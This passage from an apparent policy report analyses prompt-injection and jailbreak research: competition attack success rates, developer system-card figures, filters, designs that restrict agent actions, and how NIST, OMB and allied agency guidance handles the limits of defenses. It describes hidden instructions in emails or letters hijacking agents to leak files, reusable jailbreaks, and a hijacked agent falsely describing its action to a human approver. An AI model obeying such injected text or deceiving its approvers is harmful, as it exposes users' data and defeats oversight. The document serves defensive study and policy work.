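The rates overstate everyday risk in some ways. Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The researchers also asked the companies to switch off the filters that normally run alongside some of the models. The competition therefore tested the models alone, and a product with filters should do better.

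The rates understate the risk in another way. The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 includes all the failed attempts of people still looking for an attack that worked. Once they had found one against a Claude or GPT model, re-running it on the same model succeeded at least half the time. An attacker who has found a working attack can send it to thousands of people's agents.

Successful attacks did not get harder to find as the competition went on. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reported that they accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. Gray Swan sells red-teaming tools, so it gains from alarming results. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. However, the website gave the models random names, so participants did not know whose model they were attacking.

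An earlier competition on the same website, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Participants could attack agents directly as users as well as through outside material. According to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the competition drew more than 2 million attempts in a month and about 60,000 successes, and every agent failed. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded in both competitions, but the rules and models differed, so the similar rates do not show that agent security stayed the same.

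### Chinese, American and open models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

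The center also tried a common jailbreak on overtly malicious requests. The same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of them, and the American models responded to 8 percent. Because the jailbreak was a known technique not designed for these models, 8 percent is probably a low estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's poor showing in the Gray Swan competition supports the finding about its models, but the most vulnerable model in that competition was Google's. Later tests also suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how vulnerable its models are. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection AI tried one standard hijacking attack on 11 models, most with parameters that anyone can download. The attack never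 worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it worked on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 32.5 percent of the time in one test and 38.6 percent in the other.

Reflection AI also tested a short instruction that tells the agent to treat everything its tools return as data. With it, the attack success rate against Beam, the company's own model, fell from 3.1 to 0.3 percent in the first test and from 3.6 percent to zero in the second. The rate against Inkling 1T fell from 43.4 to 1.1 percent. These are large reductions, but they come from one fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against defenses of the same kind from about 1 percent to over 95 percent by changing the attack. Reflection AI acknowledges that it did not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

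A low attack success rate can also mislead buyers. Attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time in the first test, but the model completed just 61 percent of its ordinary tasks in that test and 22 percent in the second. An agent that does very little is hard to hijack, so buyers need to see the task completion rate alongside the attack success rate.

To test resistance to misuse, Reflection AI gave each model human-written conversations, about half of them from users trying to get around its limits, and counted how often it refused a harmful request or redirected it to something harmless. On biological weapons, the rate was 87.4 percent for Meta's Muse Glimmer, 83.3 percent for Beam and 24.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Vague or partial answers counted as failures even when they revealed nothing useful. Across all 15 kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent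 of harmful requests, and it answered only 81.5 percent of harmless ones on the same subjects.

Tests less often measure how much work such safeguards make for an attacker. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 150 minutes of an attacker's time. The testers also found that a public jailbreak, shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, still worked unchanged. "Brittle" is, if anything, a mild word for these safeguards. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones in capability, so a malicious user who does not need the newest model can avoid the better safeguards by choosing another developer.

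### Developers' own figures

The strongest evidence that defenses are improving comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Some of them give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The last column below is calculated with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts if each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding.

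| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38% in 10; 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
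| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the first row, VentureBeat the second and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) most of the rest. In every row, the measured figure is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, apparently because some scenarios resist nearly every attempt, as in CAISI's experiment. Even so, a model that looks safe with a 4.7 percent attack success rate on one attempt fails more often than not within 100.

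In the newer Gray Swan test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, failed 16.5 percent of the time. Progress at other developers was slower, with OpenAI's failure rate falling from 20.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This test is also the clearest case of joint work on developers' safeguards. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older test on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Government participation makes the figures more credible than those from a company's private test would be. But the attacks are a fixed collection, so the 2 percent score, like CAISI's 11 percent, is evidence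 only about attacks that had already been written. Opus 5 faced a stronger collection, and the test allowed 15 attempts, but the score does not show what a team could achieve by spending weeks on Opus 5 alone.

Anthropic also reported that no attack succeeded against a browser agent running on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 had been 31.5 percent before safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The Opus 5 result applies to Anthropic's own software, so part of the drop may come from the safeguards, and a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent for attacks of that kind.

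The gains are uneven in other ways. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it operated a screen, 200 attempts broke it 78.6 percent of the time. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.7 when coding. On OpenAI's test of known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services, the robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, successful attacks rose from 2 to 37 per 1,000.

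OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 family show how little one test can say about another. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with an automated red-teaming model. On OpenAI's indirect attacks the family ranks in exactly the opposite order from the Gray Swan test:

| Model | OpenAI's test of indirect attacks | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts |
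|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three by a small margin in OpenAI's figures, but a buyer who saw Gray Swan's would rule it out. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues called results for evasion and poisoning defenses "routinely incomparable", and the description also fits results for prompt injection defenses in 2026.

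### Filters, and limits on what an agent can do

Filters that run alongside a model reduce these rates but don't bring them to zero. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 in the screen test succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1 percent of cases, down from 78.6 percent, and the rate for Opus 4.8 at coding fell from 7.03 to 2.09 percent. The cut of about two thirds at coding is a real gain, but the reduction on the screen test would make little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts.

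The case for filters is better when the danger is misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and its subtitle refers to "thousands of hours" of red teaming. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock many forbidden answers. Those hours are a total across many people, so they aren't directly comparable with the 150 minutes for one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they are at least several hundred times longer. The filters made attacks harder but not impossible, and Dziemian and colleagues cite Sharma's work among the evidence that human red teamers keep getting past defenses.

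A separate line of research doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their competition that developers need designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep outside material from steering it. They cite *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), among others. Vassilev and colleagues had recommended the same general approach. The email assistant that splits its work between two models is a simple example.

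Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent according to the landlord's latest email. A stricter design also fixes the steps from the user's request alone, before any model reads the email. The steps are to open the message, extract an amount, and pay that amount to the landlord's saved account. The model that reads the email can only return a number, and ordinary program code makes the payment. If the email tells the agent to pay somebody else, no step can do so. This holds for every possible email, including ones written by an attacker who knows the design.

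The guarantee is possible because "the agent calls no tool except these two, and pays no account except this one" is an exact statement that a programmer can check in the code. Like a certificate for randomized smoothing, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented, but it covers only the property stated. The email can still claim that the rent has doubled, so a careful designer would limit the amount or ask the user to confirm. The proof also assumes that the surrounding code has no faults and that the designer chose the right restrictions.

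This restriction makes a system less flexible. If a user writes "read this email and do whatever it asks", the steps depend on the email, and a system that refuses to take steps from outside material cannot do the job. Coding agents often have to base their steps on outside material, since they read an error message and decide what to try next.

### How the caveats stand

NIST's broadest claims still hold. No test from 2025 or 2026 guarantees a model's own resistance to attack, whether through training, instructions or filters, and every published defense that Nasr and colleagues tested failed most of the time. "Empirical and limited in nature" is still an accurate description of all these defenses. Apostol Vassilev's remark that defenses lack robust assurances needs one qualification, because systems that restrict an agent's actions do provide assurances, but only about those actions. For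 the same reason, the 2025 edition's two paragraphs on agents, which offered no main defense, are out of date.

"Brittle" fits DeepSeek's safeguards and most of the 12 published defenses, but it fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well, since skilled people with full knowledge of the conversation needed about 200 attempts for each success. The statement that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection also fits some models better than others. Failure rates of 8 percent and 94 percent both show vulnerability, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers would treat them very differently. The evidence on direct attacks against the newest models comes largely from their developers, which is a reason to keep the warning and add numbers to it.

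NIST's claim that methods for testing safeguards are "nascent" has held up better than its other caveats. Developers publish far more figures than they did in January 2025, but the models within one family can still rank in opposite orders on two tests.

Schneier on Security states that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of guaranteed security, but it does little to help a buyer choose a model, since nearly every model can be attacked. How much effort an attack takes matters more for that choice.

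How hard an attack is depends on the setting as well as the model. If an operator detects every failed attempt and closes an account after three, an attacker needs about 67 accounts on average when the model gives way once in 200 attempts, but only about four when it gives way once in 12. Requiring proof of identity to open an account would seriously hinder the first attacker but only inconvenience the second. It would hinder neither if people can download the model, because a failed attempt then uses only computing time.

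Hijacking is easier to repeat than this, because the attacker can put the same text into many emails or web pages and wait. If a finished attack works half the time on a model, sending it to the agents of 10,000 users could compromise 5,000 of them, even if finding it took weeks. The relevant measure for those users is the effort of the search divided by the number of victims. None of the published success rates measures this, so a company that lets agents act on strangers' messages has more reason to restrict the agents' actions than to choose a model that fails 2 percent of the time over one that fails 5 percent.

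## What became of the caveats in later NIST and agency guidance?

Most people who secure computer systems will never read a taxonomy of attacks. They work from frameworks, catalogs of controls and agency advice, so the caveats reach them only if those documents carry them over. A later document can handle a caveat in one of four ways. It may state that the available defenses are incomplete. It may turn the caveat into a control, a measure that an organization takes because the defenses are incomplete. It may cite AI 100-2 or AI 800-1 but omit the caveat. Or it may contain neither the caveat nor the citation.

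The first two results are useful in different ways. An agency that reads that filters miss some attacks has accurate information but may not act on it. A rule that forbids a public chatbot from holding tax records protects an agency even if nobody there knows the reason for it, though someone may drop the rule when it becomes a nuisance. The test works best on single passages because a long document can give different results on different pages.

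### Two companion documents of July 2024

NIST published two relevant documents in July 2024, six months after the 2024 edition of AI 100-2. Both are final and voluntary.

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It warns that these systems are open to prompt injection and data poisoning, and that tests before release may be inadequate or may not match real conditions. It suggests red teaming against both kinds of attack. The profile therefore repeats NIST's caveat about testing but puts less emphasis on how little any defense guarantees, even after red teaming.

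The other document, SP 800-218A, extends NIST's advice on secure software development to generative AI and dual-use foundation models. It recommends that developers log and validate a model's inputs and outputs, and clean or discard any that cause concern. This control works only on inputs that a person or program recognizes as malicious, and AI 100-2 gives many examples of attacks that detectors miss.

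### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's most detailed later treatment is still a draft. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applied NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security program should achieve, to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596). For each outcome, they give general advice and then discuss three situations: securing an organization's own AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. They assign each situation a priority from 1, the most urgent, to 3. The document is an "initial preliminary draft", which comes before NIST's first full public draft, and comments closed on 30 January 2026.

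Early on, Megas and colleagues repeat the central caveat that problems in AI systems can be hard to fix because some vulnerabilities are "inherent to the AI model", its training data or the machinery around it. They are blunter about data that a model is using, writing that "AI always has the potential to leak sensitive data" within its reach. They compare two search services. One sends fixed queries to a database, so its owner can control exactly which records come back. The other uses AI to find records by meaning, so its owner has much looser control over what it shares. They conclude that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can reach while running. This turns the caveat into a working rule. An agency that connects a chatbot to medical records, for example, should protect the chatbot as it protects the records.

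The advice on resilience also covers backups. Organizations usually fix a faulty update to ordinary software by restoring the previous version, but Megas and colleagues point out that an older AI model may have the same weakness to adversarial input, and that building a resistant one may be difficult. An organization that relies on backups may therefore have no protection against a newly published attack.

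In other places, Megas and colleagues cite AI 100-2 without its limits. They recommend that organizations using AI for defense adopt adversarial training, groups of models and automatic switching to a trusted version "to ensure continuous defense operations". The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, which they cite for this recommendation, treats adversarial training as computationally demanding and harmful to accuracy. In a tool that screens network traffic, lower accuracy means more missed intrusions or more false alarms. The general column on the same row does ask organizations to understand each method's limitations, but readers have to go to AI 100-2 to learn them. Megas and colleagues also tell defenders to "prevent data leakage" with output filters, pattern detection and access controls, although "reduce" would have been consistent with both AI 100-2 and their own statement a few lines earlier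 that a model can always leak what it can reach.

The outcome on learning from security tests is an example of the fourth result. Megas and colleagues mention AI red teaming in the general column, but for organizations securing their own AI they give the outcome priority 3 and write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". They say that priority 3 does not mean unimportant, but they mention neither AI 100-2 nor its warning that tests may underestimate attackers. Testing is one of the areas in which AI differs most from other software, because developers can often confirm that they have fixed a flaw in an ordinary program, while training a model to resist one prompt gives them little evidence about how it will respond to the next.

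The profile also leaves each organization to set the risk threshold that AI 100-2 does not provide. Megas and colleagues ask organizations to include AI risks in their formal statements of how much risk they will tolerate and to update those statements regularly. This improves on AI 100-2 because an auditor can at least check that a statement exists, though an organization can still write a very tolerant one.

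### The control overlays

Federal agencies have to protect their information systems with controls from SP 800-53, NIST's main catalog of security measures, so text that NIST attaches to the catalog is more likely to change practice than a taxonomy is. Since August 2025, NIST has been preparing AI "overlays" for the catalog. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a ready-made set of controls with added guidance for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists only one publication as directly related to the project, the 2025 edition of AI 100-2.

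NIST (2026) demonstrated the method in an outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. The staff map the attacks and mitigations in AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls and note which controls an organization should already have. They then tailor the selected controls, including some the organization should already have, to the use case. The outline has two use cases, a system that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants' résumés. NIST wrote out 11 controls as examples and listed 48 more candidates. Each example ends with the ID numbers of the AI 100-2 attacks it addresses.

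Apostol Vassilev had intended this kind of use, explaining in a presentation on the 2025 edition that the new index would allow precise references to attacks and mitigations and help industry build products that check compliance. The index numbers make it easy to cite an attack in another document, but statements about how poorly a defense works have no numbers. NIST's template for a control also has a line for the attack but none for the control's known weaknesses. The caveats can therefore be lost between documents without anyone deciding to remove them.

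In its example on system monitoring, NIST writes that automated methods "identify attempts to subvert the model", such as poisoning and evasion, but does not mention the evidence in AI 100-2 that such detectors often fail. An agency could install a monitoring product, record the control as met and believe that it would notice an evasion attack.

One example turns the limits into a control. Under "quality metrics", NIST says organizations are not expected to deploy a model unless it meets metrics they have defined, which can include resilience to attack. AI 100-2 sets no such condition for release. However, the resilience benchmarks are for "known attack types". If NIST uses the same wording for agents, an agency that tolerates a 15 percent attack success rate could approve the agent in CAISI's hijacking experiment, where the rate was 11 percent, but only for older attacks.

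Differential privacy, which is on NIST's list of candidate controls, raises a similar problem. A control that required it without setting a maximum for the privacy setting ε would accept a value as loose as the 2020 Census used. NIST has not written the control's text, so it could still add a maximum or require an audit.

Some of the mapping also needs correcting. The example on denial-of-service attacks is numbered NISTAML.031, but AI 100-2 puts that number in its privacy group and gives availability attacks numbers that start with NISTAML.01. This is probably a mistake in an early outline, but a compliance product that relied on the numbers would repeat it.

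Agencies can't use the overlays yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers only the August 2025 concept paper and the January 2026 outline. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026 to announce the overlays' new name. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the first two volumes to between April and June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

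AI 800-1 has had less influence on this work. NIST names the draft among the sources for the overlays, and one planned volume is for AI developers. But NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* marks the mapping of SP 800-53 to the practices in AI 800-1 as "resources pending". Until someone completes that mapping, nothing connects NIST's statement that safeguards are "often brittle" to the control catalog. The same page says that the controls manage AI risk "using methods similar to those required for any type of software", which is true for stolen passwords and unprotected servers but much less so for jailbreaks.

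### One attack, from the taxonomy to the control

Suppose a benefits agency runs an AI assistant that reads letters from the public, looks up the writer's file and sends a reply. An attacker writes a letter with a hidden instruction to attach another claimant's file to the reply. This is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015 in AI 100-2).

NIST (2025) traces the weakness to the way generative models "combine the data and instruction channels". An attacker needs no account or password, only a way to put text where the model will read it. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting and that future work would have to test the suggested defenses. The 2025 wording is milder. Current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques", so NIST says designers may build systems on the assumption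 that such attacks will happen. It suggests using models with different permissions and well-defined interfaces to untrusted sources.

The Cybersecurity Framework has no outcome for prompt injection, so an agency's security officer must assemble a response from general ones. In the draft profile, Megas and colleagues give advice on securing AI systems that is relevant to prompt injection under at least eight outcomes.

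| Outcome | What the officer has to do | Priority | AI 100-2 cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-01 | Record adversarial input as a vulnerability | 1 | Yes |
| ID.RA-02 | Follow AI research for new jailbreaks and injection techniques | 2 | No |
| PR.AA-05 | Give the assistant only the permissions it needs | 1 | Yes |
| PR.PS-05 | Restrict, isolate or forbid the running of code | 2 | No |
| PR.IR-01 | Limit the networks the assistant can reach | 2 | Yes |
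| PR.IR-03 | Plan for a weakness that older models share | 2 | Yes |
| DE.CM-09 | Monitor the assistant's inputs, outputs and actions | 1 | Yes |
| DE.AE-02 | Analyze suspicious inputs | 2 | No |

The officer records the weakness, narrows the assistant's permissions, stops it from running code, confines it to two internal systems and logs everything it does. The assistant's job still requires it to read letters, open files and send replies, so the rule about permissions allows all three, and the hidden instruction uses only those. Afterwards, the officer can see in the log which file left the agency and who received it. The attack has succeeded even though the officer followed the advice under all eight outcomes.

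The translation still helps the officer. It places the attack in the ordinary security program, with priorities and a link to controls that auditors know. The outcome on permissions alone is linked to 12 SP 800-53 controls, including AC-06, least privilege. Some of the wording is also stronger. In AI 100-2, designers "may" assume that attacks are possible, whereas Megas and colleagues write that in most applications an agent's ability to run code "should be curtailed, sandboxed, subject to approval and monitoring, or completely disallowed". If the assistant had been able to run code, the attacker could have done far more damage, and an officer who followed this advice would have prevented that damage.

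The advice under the eight outcomes omits the statement that current mitigations fall short and both of the designs that NIST suggested. Only the advice on following research mentions prompt injection by name. The outcome on permissions includes separation of duties, the principle that the clerk who approves a payment should not also make it. An officer who knew AI 100-2 could apply this principle to models, so that the model that reads a letter cannot open files, but other officers would probably apply it only to staff.

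SP 800-53 would not fill the gap today. None of the 11 controls in NIST's outline carries the number NISTAML.015, because the outline covers predictive AI. NIST plans to publish the generative AI volume third and the one on agents last. Until then, whether the outline is enough for NIST's résumé-screening example depends on the kind of model used. If the screener is a conventional classifier, the main danger is evasion, which the outline covers. If an employer builds it on a language model, an applicant can hide an instruction in the résumé, and an officer who uses only the predictive overlay will find no control for that attack.

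Reusing the predictive controls would not always help. In the example on detecting unauthorized commands, NIST says that a system should check incoming data for system-level commands, as programmers already do to catch SQL injection. The check is reasonable for a database, whose commands have a fixed form, but an instruction in a letter can be an ordinary English sentence. Another control on NIST's list, restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, is more promising. The agency can't limit its mail to trusted people, but it could ask claimants to use a form with fixed fields, which comes close to the well-defined interface in AI 100-2. People would then no longer be able to explain their problem in their own words.

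A short control could preserve the caveat: a model that reads text from outside the agency may not both open personal files and send messages. An auditor could check compliance in the system's settings without judging how well the model resists attack.

### Requests for information and workshop reports

Other NIST documents from 2026 collect information rather than set controls. In January, CAISI published a request for information on the security of AI agents and took comments until March. CAISI asked about threats particular to agents, ways to measure and improve their security, and ways to restrict the environment an agent works in. The last question makes sense only if the agent itself may fail, so the caveat had at least shaped what CAISI asked.

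NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI systems discusses how difficult this is, which matters to anyone who, like the benefits officer, has a log as their last protection. IR 8621, a 2026 report on a workshop about managing AI incidents, also covers contract terms, which mainly concern buyers. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 cover preparing for and responding to incidents, so they apply mostly after a defense has failed.

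### Guidance from the NSA, CISA and allied agencies

In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign counterparts in publishing guidance for organizations that run AI systems built by others. It mostly recommended familiar security measures, such as strict access controls, protected networks, testing and logging.

CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom went further on AI agents in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They repeated the caveat and recommended controls based on it. According to CyberScoop, they warned that instructions embedded in data can hijack an agent, and acknowledged that the security field has not fully caught up with such systems. TechInformed reported that they told organizations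 not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The advice about where to begin would have protected the benefits agency better than the eight outcomes in the draft profile. An assistant that starts by answering general questions about opening hours and eligibility has no access to claimants' files, so it cannot send them to an attacker. The attack still works on the model but does little harm. This protection weakens as the agency gives the assistant more to do, and the two news reports do not mention a test for deciding when an agent should get wider access. An agency might expand access after six months without an incident, but the lack of incidents may only mean that nobody attacked the assistant.

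The agencies also recommended that each agent have a verified, cryptographically protected identity and credentials that expire quickly, CyberScoop reported. These measures help against impostors and stolen credentials, and they make it possible to trace an action to the agent that took it. They do little against hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has its own identity and valid credentials. The file system receives a request from an authorized assistant, and the agent's identity does not show whose instructions it was following.

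The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the agent could have it classify a harmful action as routine. Human approval fully meets the test for a control because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. It can still fail if the approver sees only the agent's own description, because a hijacked agent can describe the action falsely. In the public competition on agent hijacking, most successful attacks had to keep the harmful action out of the agent's final answer. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and file, taken from the software that carries out the action. Approval also becomes less reliable at high volume, since a clerk who approves 300 replies a day will not read each one closely.

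The remark that some companies admit prompt injection may never be solved came from CyberScoop, not the six agencies. But one of the six, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had made a similar point in December 2025, when it argued that the usual comparison with SQL injection is misleading. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model does not separate them internally, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way. If that is right, NIST's suggestion of checking for hidden commands as one checks for SQL injection would be a poor model for the overlay on generative AI.

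The British statement is stronger than NIST's. "Current mitigations do not offer full protection" leaves open the possibility that next year's will, so an agency could reasonably buy a filter now and wait for a better one. "May never" implies that the agency should plan for a permanent weakness. Nobody has proved that the weakness is permanent, and a future model that separates instructions from data would undermine the prediction, but an agency that plans for a permanent weakness and turns out to be wrong loses less than one that waits for a fix that never comes. The Centre also advised that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In AI 100-2, NIST explains how to design systems around an untrustworthy model but never says that designers should sometimes avoid using one.

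## Do federal buying rules and contracts reflect the caveats?

Agencies can ignore advice, but a vendor whose contract requires it to follow a NIST document must do so, even though NIST describes the document's use as voluntary.

Such a term can get into a contract in several ways. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, can order agencies to include it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, can write it into a standard clause. Congress can tell a department what to demand from suppliers, and an individual agency can draft the term itself. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls the tools that turn general principles into working procedures "intermediate instruments."

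GSA has already made voluntary NIST text binding by citing it in its new contract clause on language models. The clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data while doing certain kinds of AI work, which GSA defines by reference to an appendix of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). GSA also defines open-source components by reference to SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Neither NIST passage concerns the weakness of defenses. The law firms and trade press that have described the clause report no reference to AI 100-2 or AI 800-1, so there is no evidence that the caveats shaped it.

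### OMB's rules on using AI

The main rules for agencies are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), numbered M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10. M-25-21 does not mention NIST, but its seven factors that can create or worsen risk include "the adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI," such as someone deliberately making a model misclassify an input. It also lists outputs that make it easier for people to do intentional harm, which is close to what AI 800-1 calls misuse risk. It does not address how well defenses against either danger work.

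OMB's definition of risk covers only risks that affect the outcome of a decision or action. It excludes risks to the security and confidentiality of the data that agencies give to models. The definition therefore covers an applicant altering a scanned document to fool a fraud detector. If a hidden instruction makes a chatbot send out somebody's tax file, the agency's general information security rules apply instead, because the agency has lost input data.

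OMB and NIST's staff also give security officers different advice on how sensitive a model is. In the draft Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues treat a model as generally having the same sensitivity as its training data. OMB advises agencies to assess whether a model could reveal that data, but warns them not to assume that the two pose the same privacy risks. Some models leak much less of their training data than others. But OMB gives this advice while encouraging agencies to share their models, and an officer who follows it is more likely to approve sharing.

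The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, benefits or safety, or a few other listed interests. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. An employee who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor the system and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these steps.

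OMB requires agencies to test AI systems and assess their impact, but neither duty includes adversarial testing. The tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", and an agency without access to the model may send it queries and examine the answers. In AI 800-1, NIST recommends that testers know at least as much about a system as an attacker would. The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, but it need not cover attackers. An official can therefore sign a complete assessment without having seen how often attacks succeed.

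OMB also tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The official's signature suggests that mitigation need not remove all the risk, since otherwise the official would have nothing to accept. An agency can therefore keep a system with a known weakness if a named person takes responsibility for it. A literal reading might rule out any language model that handles outside text, because nobody can fully prevent prompt injection.

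OMB's approach improves on AI 100-2 and AI 800-1, which leave the decision to an organization and require nobody to sign. But OMB wants officials to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose people responsible for the results of the program that uses the AI. Those officials have a strong interest in keeping the system running and may know little about attacks on it.

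An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although a pilot that reads real mail and opens real files is as exposed as a finished system. Agencies have to publish summaries of their waivers, which auditors can use as a starting point. The requirements do not apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

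### OMB's rules on buying AI

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals from that date. It replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

Under OMB memo M-25-22, a contract must let the agency evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide enough access and time for this. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must require results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, where practicable. The contract must also describe the vendor's test procedures and may not stop the agency from sharing the results internally. An agency could use these rights to have a red team attack the product, but OMB does not ask for that or name any attack on models.

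When an agency runs its own evaluation, OMB says the vendor should not have access to the test data, which should resemble the data in actual use. Keeping the data from the vendor addresses a problem NIST raises in AI 800-1, that a model may have seen the answers to public tests. But a test on realistic data may miss weaknesses to attacks, because ordinary data contains very few of them. If one email in 100,000 carries a hidden instruction, a test on 10,000 typical emails has about a 90 percent chance of containing no attacks, and the assistant could get a perfect score without facing one.

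M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Whether a product qualifies depends on how widely it is available and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An email program that gains an AI assistant in a routine update might qualify, even though the assistant reads messages from strangers. The exemption makes sense for spelling correction, but OMB's two criteria don't cover what the AI can access or who can send it text.

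The most useful advice may be OMB's on updates, which encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the previous version if it does not. A new version can be easier to attack than the old one, as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was when coding, so a good result at the time of purchase may not hold a year later. OMB lets each agency decide whether the standards cover attacks.

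### Vendor disclosures under the bias rules

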